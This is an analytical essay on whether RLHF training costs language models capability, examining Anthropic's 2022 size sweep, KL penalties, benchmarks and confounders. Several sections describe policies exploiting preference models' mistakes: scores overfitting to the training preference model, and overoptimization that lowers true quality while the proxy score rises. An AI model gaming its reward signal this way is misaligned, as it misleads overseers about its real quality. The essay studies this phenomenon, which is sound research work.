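Of the three experiments, this one bears most directly on the alignment tax, because it tests whether training for a good assistant is compatible with a separate skill. However, that skill is judging summaries, and a preference model could judge summaries and conversations equally well even if a policy trained on its scores lost factual knowledge or wrote worse code.

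Bai and colleagues linked the conflict between training goals to the alignment tax. They argued that behaving in an aligned way is one more capability, and that larger models learn new tasks from fewer examples and forget less of what they knew. If that is right, the same property of large models could shrink both the conflict and the tax. The sweeps fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the two trends had separate causes.

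### Accuracy and model size

Bai and colleagues also fitted a formula to the accuracy of preference models trained only on helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 72%. The study does not state the base of the logarithm, which changes the predicted benefit of size considerably. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives:

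| Base of the logarithm | 13 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.0% | 71.3% |
| e (natural logarithm) | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 71.8% |

Making the model 4,000 times larger adds between 2.5 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. Raising the harmlessness weight from 1 to 10 widened the gap in helpfulness accuracy between the smallest and largest models by 5.9 points. So the conflict between goals can affect a small preference model's accuracy about as much as its size does.

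The coefficient for data is about twice the coefficient for parameters. Whatever the base of the logarithm, the fit therefore predicts that doubling the number of comparisons improves accuracy about as much as making the model 4.4 times larger, which is slightly more than one step in Anthropic's series of seven sizes.

The formula does not fit other data well. Trends were less regular for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. On the summaries, accuracy changed fairly sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The team wondered whether this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

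Larger preference models do not always perform better. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and tested them on other datasets. Larger models were better at spotting responses with deliberate flaws. On questions with a definite correct answer, mainly the larger models improved with more training. On people's subjective preferences, there was no trend with size. The paper attributes this partly to style, because some of these tests reward longer or richer responses, and the models became more neutral about style as training scaled up. Anthropic's crowdworkers also made subjective judgements, but its preference models had trained on judgements from the same workers, so they could learn those workers' tastes.

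The benefit of using comparisons also depends on the task. Askell and colleagues compared preference modelling with imitation learning, which trains a model only on the better example in each pair. Preference modelling did much better on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation in HellaSwag, and saying which of two situations is more pleasant. It also tended to gain more from model size on these tasks. The two methods performed about equally on yes-or-no tasks, such as whether code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. Helpfulness is mostly a matter of degree, which favours learning it from comparisons. The models in this experiment had trained on examples from HellaSwag and Lambada, so their results on those tasks do not measure an alignment tax.

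## RLHF-trained models against base models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

RLHF lowered test scores in Anthropic's smaller models and raised them in the two largest, at 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in the average over seven language tests and on HumanEval for models finetuned on code. The gains were modest, and on the language tests they disappeared when each question came with worked examples. As in the 2021 study, the results are plotted as curves without listed scores, so only the direction and rough size of each change are clear.

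### The training run

Each policy in the size sweep started as a context-distilled model. Each prompt was a conversation of one or more turns ending with a message from the person, and the policy wrote one reply of up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusted the policy based on the preference model's score.

About 137,000 of the prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations. The team generated another 369,000, nearly three quarters of the total, by showing a large language model about ten good human queries and having it write more. Policies learned about as efficiently from the generated prompts as from the collected ones, so the team used both for variety.

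Training covered only one reply per prompt, so the policy was never trained to continue a conversation it had begun. Bai and colleagues planned to add such training later, with another model writing the person's side.

PPO makes replies that scored better than expected more likely, and replies that scored worse less likely. It keeps each update small but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over a whole training run. With Anthropic's setting of 0.2, PPO stops rewarding increases in an output's probability once it is 20% higher than when the policy produced the output. If the probability starts at 10%, for example, PPO rewards increases only up to 12%. The next round measures the 20% from the new probability, so ten rounds could raise it to 62%.

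### How weak the KL penalty was

To limit the total change, Anthropic subtracted a penalty from the preference model's score:

r_total = r_PM − λ × D_KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

Here r_PM is the preference model's score, and D_KL is the KL divergence between the current policy and the context-distilled model it started from. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the weight on harmlessness comparisons, also written λ.

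The formula follows earlier OpenAI work on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the preference model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy.

Anthropic set λ to 0.001, which makes the KL penalty very weak. If training has moved a policy to a KL divergence of 100, the penalty is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points of preference model score. A gain of 0.1 points is enough to offset it. By the formula that converts score differences into probabilities, that gain means people would prefer the new reply to the old one 1 / (1 + e^−0.1) of the time, or about 52.5%.

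Yet a KL divergence of 100 is a large change. KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so a typical reply would be e^100 (a 44-digit number) times as likely as before. In a 128-token reply, each token would be about 2.2 times as likely on average.

| KL divergence from the initial policy | Penalty in points | Preference rate that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.0042 | 50.1% |
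| 100 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 73.1% |

The first row is the study's estimate for a much simpler method, in which the initial model writes 64 replies and a preference model picks the best. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below the value in the second row. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Another of their findings shows how little the penalty could have held the policies back. For much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The reason they suggested is that KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, before training begins. A small change of size d therefore raises it by an amount proportional to d², while the score, which nobody had yet optimized, rises in proportion to d. The score gain is then proportional to √D_KL,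 and the total reward changes by

c × √D_KL − λ × D_KL

where c is the slope of the line. With an invented slope of 0.3, a divergence of 100 brings a gain of 3 points and a penalty of 0.1. The total would keep rising until √D_KL reached c / (2λ) = 150, a divergence of 22,500. The straight line would surely break down long before that, but the penalty would not be what stopped the policy. The low learning rate, 1% of the rate in pretraining, and the limited length of training probably did more to keep the policies near their starting points.

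A penalty this weak leaves a policy fairly free to exploit the preference model's mistakes. To see how much this happened, the team split the human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one preference model and scored its replies with the other as a check. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the preference model used in training were higher, so part of the apparent improvement was overfitting.

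More recent evidence suggests that a weak KL penalty is an unlikely cause of lost abilities, even though little else tied the policy to its earlier behaviour. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, in separate runs on mathematics, science questions and tool use. As the model improved at each task, its performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval, hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting.

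Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs, which it was already likely to produce, so it tends to find a solution close to its starting point. Training on example answers from elsewhere can move it much further. This distance, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicted forgetting fairly well. A simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images.

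Qwen 2.5 3B is about the same size as Anthropic's 2.7-billion-parameter model, which did lose capabilities in alignment training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce capabilities in a model of that size. But the two cases differ in more than the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and correctness is much harder to exploit than a preference model's estimate of what people like. Their model had also already been through instruction training.

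### The average over seven tests

Bai and colleagues compared each RLHF-trained model with its base model by average accuracy on MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA. On the zero-shot versions, small RLHF-trained models scored lower than their base models, a loss the team described as "severe", while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher.

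They put the boundary at about 10 billion parameters, but the sweep included no models between 2.7 billion and 13 billion, so the change from tax to bonus could lie anywhere in that range. Canale (2026) repeats the figure in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, summarizing the result as a tax below about 10 billion parameters and a bonus at 13 billion and 52 billion. The 10 billion figure is not a measured threshold and should not be expected to apply to other families of models.

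On the few-shot versions, the two largest RLHF-trained models performed about the same as their base models, so their advantage was limited to questions without examples. This suggests that the advantage came from the extensive practice RLHF gives a model at responding to requests, since a base model may not treat a bare question as a request for an answer. Worked examples give the base model much of the same information, and in these tests they were enough for it to catch up. If the large models had gained knowledge or reasoning ability from RLHF, some of their advantage should have remained.

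Bai and colleagues similarly asked whether RLHF in general teaches new skills or is "simply focusing the model on generating a sub-distribution of existing behaviors". They suggested that a model may only be refocusing while its score rises in line with the square root of the KL divergence, as it did for much of training. They called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and did not settle it.

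The few-shot result may be more reassuring than the zero-shot gain, which could hide a loss of capability. A model that forgot some facts but became much better at recognizing questions might still score higher zero-shot. Worked examples remove most of the base model's disadvantage, so a real loss of knowledge should be easier to see in few-shot scores. The few-shot average showed no such loss at 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

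The team also used the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores to judge how well the training had worked. They reasoned that a truly helpful model should do as well with only an instruction as a base model does with examples. They wrote that their models were "very far from achieving this level of performance". On TruthfulQA, RLHF helped large models, and helped more as size increased, but it closed slightly less than half of the gap.

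### The exception: TriviaQA

TriviaQA was the only zero-shot test on which RLHF did not help the larger models. Bai and colleagues reported the exception without explaining it.

TriviaQA is unusual among the seven tests because it requires the model to recall a fact without a list of options or a passage that points to the answer. In the study's example, the question is which musical featured a certain song, and the model has to answer "My Fair Lady". One possibility is that RLHF weakens factual recall even in large models, and that the other tests require too little recall to show it.

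The RLHF-trained models may also have retained the answers but become less likely to give them in the form the test required. A model trained to reply in friendly sentences may give a low probability to a bare title. The team ran into this problem when they tested for gender bias. RLHF-trained models were more than ten times less likely than plain or context-distilled ones to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which made the results too noisy to use. The team warned that this can make rigidly formatted tests hard to apply to RLHF-trained models. Having people grade free-form answers to the trivia questions from both models would help separate a loss of knowledge from a change of style.

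TriviaQA is one of seven tests, so it also has little influence on the average. School science has much more weight because three of the tests cover it (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA). An average with one science test and three trivia tests would have been less favourable to the same models.

### The claims Anthropic made

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities and answered that, for large language models, "the answer seems to be an almost-categorical no". A heading in their introduction reads "Essentially No Cost to Performance". They wrote that RLHF-trained models tend to beat their base models on "virtually all evaluations", and concluded that there is little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

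Later, discussing the programming results, they were more restrained, writing that "as with our other evaluations, the improvements in performance from RLHF are modest". This is consistent with the earlier claim, because RLHF can have no capability cost and still bring only a small gain. But "virtually all evaluations" is too broad. It fits the zero-shot tests, but the large models' few-shot scores only matched those of the base models. The claim that there is essentially no capability cost is better supported, at least on average, for two model sizes and this set of tests.

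Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models". A laboratory that had tested models only up to 2.7 billion parameters would have found a severe loss of capability and might have abandoned the method.

RLHF could make a small assistant more pleasant to use but worse at exam questions. Crowdworkers preferred RLHF-trained models to context-distilled ones, even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. The team judged that RLHF improved helpfulness and harmlessness far more than increasing model size did.

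The alignment tax is harder to compare across sizes because Anthropic applied roughly the same training at every size and accepted whatever level of helpfulness and harmlessness resulted. Canale argues instead for measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety. The sweep compares how much capability models lose under a given training procedure, and a small model could lose even more if it were trained to behave as well as a large one.

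### Do large models forget less?

Bai and colleagues attributed the trend partly to large models' resistance to forgetting, but they based this on earlier research and did not measure forgetting themselves.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested part of this explanation by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on supervised chemistry examples and tracking their performance on older benchmarks. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size showed the same trade-off, in which high accuracy on chemistry always came with a substantial loss on the older benchmarks.

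These sizes span almost exactly the range in which RLHF went from reducing the capabilities of Anthropic's models to improving them. If resistance to forgetting grew quickly between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, this experiment should have had a good chance of detecting it. However, it used supervised fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting. The experiment's result therefore weakens the general claim that larger models forget less, but it doesn't show how forgetting under RLHF changes with model size.

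Reduced forgetting also doesn't fully explain the results. It could bring the alignment tax down to zero, but a model that forgot nothing would only match its base model. Something else must cause the zero-shot bonus, and the few-shot results suggest it may be better recognition of the task. Large models may have more ability that a question without examples fails to bring out, and so more to gain from training that helps them respond to questions.

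### Conversation training and code

The programming experiment was a harder test of whether alignment training damages a specialized skill. Bai and colleagues gave the models finetuned on Python the standard RLHF training, with the same preference data and prompts as before. The data contained hardly any code, because the crowdworkers had not been told to ask about programming and most probably knew little about it. Pretraining had included some code, and the website comparisons used to prepare the preference models perhaps included a little.

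Long RLHF training on ordinary conversation generally lowered the share of HumanEval problems that the smaller programming models solved in one attempt, and raised it for the larger ones. The team presumed that the larger models had become better at following instructions in general, which could well help with HumanEval's English descriptions.

The team left out the code-finetuned model with about 3 billion parameters because RLHF was unstable on it. That leaves no programming results between 810 million and 13 billion parameters, a sixteenfold difference in size. Like the language tests, the programming results show RLHF reducing performance in small models and improving it in large ones, but they do little to show at what size the effect reverses.

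HumanEval scores also depend on how a model samples its code. RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, much as a lower temperature does. If the RLHF and base models are tested at the same temperature, one may score higher only because that temperature suits it better.

To rule this out, the team searched over sampling settings for the two 52-billion-parameter models. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each with a top-p of 0.95 and of 1 (no tokens cut off). They calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests, for k = 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100. For each k, they took each model's best score over the ten combinations of temperature and top-p. The RLHF-trained model scored higher at every k.

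The 52-billion-parameter RLHF model's lead at k = 100 suggests that its first-attempt gains did not come from eliminating rarer solutions that were sometimes right. RLHF could have raised pass@1 by making the model settle on its most likely solution, and lowered pass@100 by removing the others. Extra attempts help only if the model's solutions vary. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, while a model that always writes the same function gains nothing from the extra attempts.

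Choosing the best of ten settings on the test itself inflates the scores somewhat, but both models were tested with the same ten settings. A more important limitation is that the search covered only the largest size, so it doesn't show whether other settings would have reduced the losses in the small models.

### Prompting did better than RLHF

Bai and colleagues also tried the HHH prompt on the code-finetuned models without RLHF. At 52 billion parameters, the prompted model did better on HumanEval than the RLHF-trained one for many values of k. They describe the difference as slight in the main text.

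The prompt had an advantage over RLHF because it included a couple of Python examples and, as in the 2021 tests, the assistant's claim to have already tested the function. The study gives no score for the RLHF-trained model with the same prompt, which would have been a fairer comparison.

A prompt of a few thousand words, with no change to the model's parameters, drew more working code from the same model than RLHF did. The model could therefore already write that code, and RLHF brought out only some of that ability. The programming bonus also depends on the baseline, because the RLHF model does better than the plain code-finetuned model but slightly worse than the prompted one.

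Developers might still choose RLHF because it avoids the running cost of a long prompt and because crowdworkers strongly preferred the trained assistants in conversation. But its effect on HumanEval would not justify choosing it over a good prompt.

### Buggy code

A base model tends to write worse code when its input contains buggy code, because it was trained to predict text and a file with several mistakes is likely to contain more. A helpful assistant should instead write the best code it can whatever the quality of the input, since someone who pastes in faulty code usually wants working code back.

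The team added buggy code to the HumanEval prompts to see whether RLHF had produced this change. The RLHF-trained models did no better than the code-finetuned models they started from, even after another search over temperature and top-p. Bai and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their work, noting that one would hope for more from a fully aligned model.

The test is evidence about the quality of the alignment as much as its cost. RLHF made the large models somewhat better at producing what a user would want when the prompts were clean, but it made no measurable difference with buggy prompts, where helping the user requires different code from imitating the input. This may be because the training data contained so little code that the models had few chances to learn what a programmer wants.

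### Predicting Stack Overflow answers

On one measure, predicting the text of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, RLHF made the models worse, with no reported exception for large ones. The team compared code-finetuned models with and without RLHF, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using both good and bad answers as judged by upvotes.

The RLHF-trained models had a higher language modeling loss than the models without RLHF, which means they were worse at predicting text. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each actual token. A model that gives each actual token a probability of 25% has a loss of about 1.39, and at 20% the loss is about 1.61.

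The RLHF models were better, however, at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. The gap between the average log-probabilities of the two was consistently larger after RLHF. In an invented example, a model's loss might rise from 1.4 to 1.6 on popular answers and from 1.8 to 2.2 on unpopular ones. It would then predict both kinds less well, but the gap between them would grow from 0.4 to 0.6.

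Bai and colleagues read the larger gap as a sign that RLHF-trained models are better judges of quality. Part of the gap could also arise because these models concentrate their probability on fewer outputs, which tends to increase the differences between log-probabilities whether or not the models' judgement has improved. The team noticed such an effect in their gender bias results, where the RLHF-trained model behaved much like a context-distilled model with its temperature set to about 0.6.

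The researchers attributed the higher loss to the change of objective, since RLHF trains a model to write replies that score well instead of predicting what people on the internet would write. Few users of an assistant would notice or mind. But some applications depend on the base model's ability to predict text, such as compressing text or flagging passages that look out of place. For those purposes, RLHF had an alignment tax at 52 billion parameters too.

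## What differed between small and large models besides size

Bai and colleagues thought small models had an alignment tax partly because they forget more during further training. But Anthropic's small and large models also differed in ways other than size, most of which favoured the largest model. Some of these differences could have increased the small models' tax.

### Preference data from the largest models

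Almost all of the responses that crowdworkers compared came from models with 52 billion parameters. Smaller models contributed a very small share of the data, through some comparisons between model sizes. At first, Anthropic had only a context-distilled model to show the workers. Later it added a version that wrote several responses, most often 16, and showed the one that a 52-billion-parameter preference model scored highest.

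A preference model trained on this data learns to tell better from worse responses written by a 52-billion-parameter model. Small models are more likely to lose track of a conversation or produce sentences that make no sense, and the training data contains few responses like that. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, and a model's judgements of them tend to be less reliable.

An example from the 2022 study shows that preference models can badly misjudge unfamiliar text. A person asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it claims to have done the search and confidently explains the process, but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The preference models strongly favoured the second response. Anthropic's researchers had written this example, and Bai and colleagues suggested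 that the preference models may have made this mistake because they had trained only on responses written by models.

If the scores are unreliable, RLHF can reward a small policy for changes that don't improve its responses and can damage its other abilities. This would exaggerate the tax in small models. In a footnote to their benchmark results, Bai and colleagues called this "one possible caveat" to the finding that RLHF degrades smaller models.

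The size of the preference model may matter too. In separate experiments on how reliable RLHF is, the team trained policies of all seven sizes against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In another set of runs, they trained each policy against a preference model of its own size. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. The team concluded that larger preference models are harder to exploit.

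Bai and colleagues do not specify the size of the preference model used to train the policies in the benchmark results. If each policy learned from a preference model of its own size, the small policies had a weaker preference model, and one trained on responses unlike theirs. If all the policies learned from the largest preference model, only the difference in responses remains a concern.

Removing this confounder would require collecting comparisons between each model's own responses, and collecting more as the model changes during training. Anthropic did something similar for its largest models, retraining the preference models and policies about once a week on data that included responses from recent policies. To test whether this helped, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from the original context-distilled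 model, while two thirds of the second's comparisons came from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the responses matters even when the amount of data is the same. Small models didn't get this benefit because the new data still came mainly from the largest models.

### Unstable runs and shared settings

Small policies were also generally harder to train. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because the preference models had been trained on so few responses like those the small policies produced. In the reliability experiments, some runs became unstable and the team cut them short.

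The main size sweep used a setting that tends to be less stable. PPO can use each response for more than one round of updates, and the team found that more rounds typically gave more stable results. They used one round in the main sweep, two in the reliability experiments and four for the policies retrained weekly. The reliability runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 25,000 samples, which usually helps with stability, but some still failed. Those runs didn't produce the benchmark scores, so their failures don't show that any of the benchmarked policies broke down.

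Instability could have pushed the results in either direction. A run that stops early has less time to change the model, which would probably lower the alignment tax, but continuing an unstable run may badly damage the model, which would raise the tax. The HumanEval results omit the 3-billion-parameter programming model because of instability, and including it could also have moved the curve either way.

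The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, is another possible cause. Anthropic set it as a fixed fraction of the pretraining rate, and developers commonly pretrain small models at higher rates than large ones. If Anthropic did this, its small models also had higher learning rates during RLHF.

Bai and colleagues said they had limited experience with reinforcement learning on large language models. They described their searches for good settings as "rudimentary" and expected to do better with practice. They did not say whether they tuned the settings separately for each model size. The comparison would be fairer if researchers put the same effort into tuning every size and reported every run, including the failures.

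### A teacher with 52 billion parameters

In context distillation, models of every size were trained to match the predictions of the prompted 52-billion-parameter model. The 52-billion-parameter model itself therefore only had to learn to make its own prompted predictions without the prompt. Bai and colleagues noted that its loss fell to very low values.

In distillation, a smaller model had to make up for the missing prompt and also imitate a much more capable model. It could learn to compensate for the lack of a prompt fairly well, but no amount of training would let a 13-million-parameter model match the predictions of a 52-billion-parameter one. Distillation used only 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the pretraining total, but its learning rate started at 5% of the pretraining rate, five times the rate in RLHF.

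Distilling small models from a stronger model's predictions could raise or lower their alignment tax. This training can improve a weaker model, which would hide part of the tax. It may also have kept the small models from learning to write worse code. They did so when given the HHH prompt, and distilling them from their own prompted predictions might have carried that effect over to when the prompt was absent. On the other hand, a student that cannot match its teacher may end up with vague predictions, as Ye and colleagues argued about this kind of training.

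The benchmark comparison cannot separate these effects from those of RLHF, because it compares the finished model with the base model. The total tax has two parts:

base − RLHF = (base − distilled) + (distilled − RLHF)

Suppose a small base model scores 50%, its distilled version scores 46%, and the distilled version scores 44% after RLHF. The total drop is 6 points, but RLHF caused only 2 of them. If the distilled version had scored 52% instead, RLHF would have lowered the score by 8 points, and the gain from distillation would have offset 2 of them.

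The 2021 study offers some evidence that distillation is not the main cause of the trend. Askell and colleagues found that distillation lowered Lambada scores only slightly, and by about the same amount at every model size. But Lambada is just one of the seven tests in the 2022 average.

Bai and colleagues did not discuss whether the choice of teacher affected the benchmark trend. Testing all three versions of each model would show how much of the tax comes from distillation. Repeating the sweep with each model as its own teacher would show whether the choice of teacher matters.

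### The same 400 billion tokens for every model

Because Anthropic pretrained every model on 400 billion tokens, the smallest had about 4,000 times as much text per parameter as the largest.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter, counting the embedding table | Multiple of 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 30,800 | 8,700 | 1,540 |
| 42 million | 9,500 | 4,300 | 480 |
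| 197 million | 2,030 | 1,430 | 100 |
| 810 million | 490 | 430 | 25 |
| 2.7 billion | 150 | 140 | 7 |
| 13 billion | 31 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 52 billion | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.4 |

The last column compares the first column of ratios, which leaves out the embedding table, with 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about this ratio gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing. The two models that gained from RLHF had at most 1.5 times this ratio, while all the smaller ones had at least 7 times it.

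More recent research suggests that this difference could matter. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how very long pretraining affects fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the human preference data that Anthropic had released with the 2022 study, choosing the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following results.

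The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but the fine-tuned versions did not. Compared with the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens, the one pretrained on 3 trillion was about 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, the school science test that Anthropic used. Overall, it did about as well as a copy pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and in OLMo-1B it appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

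The copies came from a single training run, so they also differed in how far the learning rate had fallen when the developers saved them. To rule this out, the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. These models are close in size to Anthropic's two smallest.

The researchers first added random noise to the models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did steadily more damage to a model's ability to predict general web text the longer the model had been pretrained, and higher learning rates made the damage worse. The researchers call this increase in damage with longer pretraining "progressive sensitivity".

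Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually made the 30-million-parameter models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, including mathematics and Python. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but the model then learned less of the new task.

Springer and colleagues also worked out why this might happen, using a much simpler kind of network that learns the features of its data one at a time. Suppose the original task requires a value of σ_old for some feature and the new task requires σ_new. Fine-tuning moves the feature from the first value to the second and adds roughly this much to the error on the original task:

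(σ_new − σ_old)²

Each feature the network has learned adds a squared term to the damage. Because a square is never negative, learning another feature can increase the total damage but cannot reduce it. A feature the network has not learned adds no damage. Longer pretraining teaches the network more features, so it increases how much the network can forget.

An alignment tax can grow even without catastrophic overtraining. Suppose longer pretraining raises a base model's score from 50% to 54% and its fine-tuned version's score from 48% to 49%. The fine-tuned model still improves, but the tax grows from 2 points to 5. Progressive sensitivity is therefore enough to raise the tax in models trained on a lot of text per parameter.

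Applying this to Anthropic's models is an inference, because nobody has repeated the 2022 training on models with different amounts of pretraining. The harm appeared in OLMo-1B at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. Anthropic's two smallest models were well beyond that, even with the embedding table included in their parameter counts, and the 197-million-parameter model was somewhat below it. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no catastrophic overtraining at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, and Anthropic's 2.7-billion-parameter model had about a third as many tokens per parameter. Overtraining is therefore a plausible cause of part of the capability loss in the smallest models, but a much less likely one at 2.7 billion parameters.

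Tokens per parameter may not be the only factor in when the damage begins. Springer and colleagues also left reinforcement learning to future work, and evidence from Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that it disturbs earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. The findings of Springer and colleagues may apply more directly to context distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's predictions at a higher learning rate.

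Neither Anthropic study discusses this possibility, and the research on overtraining came three years later. The seven models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so tokens per parameter always fall as size rises, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using these models' results alone.

One solution would be to pretrain each model on 20 tokens per parameter, but the smallest would then see only 260 million tokens and would know very little. It would be better to save copies of each model during pretraining, as OLMo's developers did, and give every copy the same alignment training. If copies of the same model lost more capability in alignment training the longer they had been pretrained, overtraining would be part of the explanation.

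The answer also matters for newer models, which developers often train on far more text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues point out that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,900 per parameter, close to the figure for Anthropic's 197-million-parameter model. If overtraining raises the alignment tax, a modern model with 8 billion parameters could lose more capability than we would expect from Anthropic's size trend.

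### How far training moved each model

Anthropic trained every policy in roughly the same way, but the same training can change one model much more than another. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between a model before and after training predicts fairly well how much it forgets. If RLHF changed the small policies more by this measure, that may be why they lost more capability, and a large policy that changed as much might have lost just as much.

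Bai and colleagues found that the lines relating the preference model's score to the square root of the KL divergence were roughly parallel across model sizes when the same preference models trained and evaluated the policies. Raising the score by 1 point therefore required about the same KL divergence at every size. They suggested predicting from this how well a large policy would do after RLHF, by training a small one and measuring the large model's score before training.

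Small models start with lower scores, though, so they have to move further to reach the same level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score rises by 0.3 points for each unit of √D_KL. A large model starts at 0 and a small one at −1.5, and both train until they reach 1.5.

| | Starting score | Gain needed | √D_KL | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small model | −1.5 | 3 | 10 | 100 |

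To reach the same reward, the small model needs twice the gain and four times the KL divergence, so a comparison at equal reward would probably make the small models' alignment tax look worse. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether small models lose more even when training changes them by the same amount. Anthropic's benchmark comparison held neither reward nor KL divergence equal, and Bai and colleagues did not discuss how that choice might affect the trend.

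Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provide some evidence about policies of different sizes. They wanted to know how far they could optimize a policy for a preference model's score before its responses got worse. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They trained other preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate this model, and then trained policies to maximize the imitations' scores.

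True quality rose at first and later fell, even though the imitation's score kept going up. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted it with this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

The number α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the preference model's mistakes reduce it. With a natural logarithm, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 1, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 106 when β is 0.3 and about 403 when β is 0.25. A modest improvement in the preference model can therefore let a policy train much further before its responses get worse.

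Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the preference model grew, while α hardly changed. Policy size made much less difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the imitation's score and the true quality was also nearly the same, so both policies exploited the preference model's mistakes about equally.

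After the same number of training steps, however, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less from its starting point than the smaller one. If Anthropic's models behaved the same way, its small policies ended up further from their starting points than its large ones, which would exaggerate the tax in small models. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, one five times the size of the other, while Anthropic's largest model was 4,000 times the size of its smallest. They warned that a closer study might find trends they had missed.

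Their results also suggest that if a preference model makes more mistakes on a small policy's responses because they are unfamiliar, β should be higher for that policy and its true quality should peak sooner. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, with new human judgements in each round, raises the final quality by β × d × log k. This gain grows with β, so small policies could have benefited most from new judgements of their own responses.

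*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes a similar theoretical connection between data and distance, deriving limits that account for the square-root relationship. It recommends that developers let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the effective number of comparisons for each prompt. According to the paper, slower growth misses possible improvements, and faster growth risks training the policy to exploit the preference model.

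Even at equal KL divergence, two models may have changed in different ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate preference model. It found that the formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these methods well too, and that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as response length. A small policy that learns mainly to write longer answers may lose different abilities from a large one that learns to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues also noted that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

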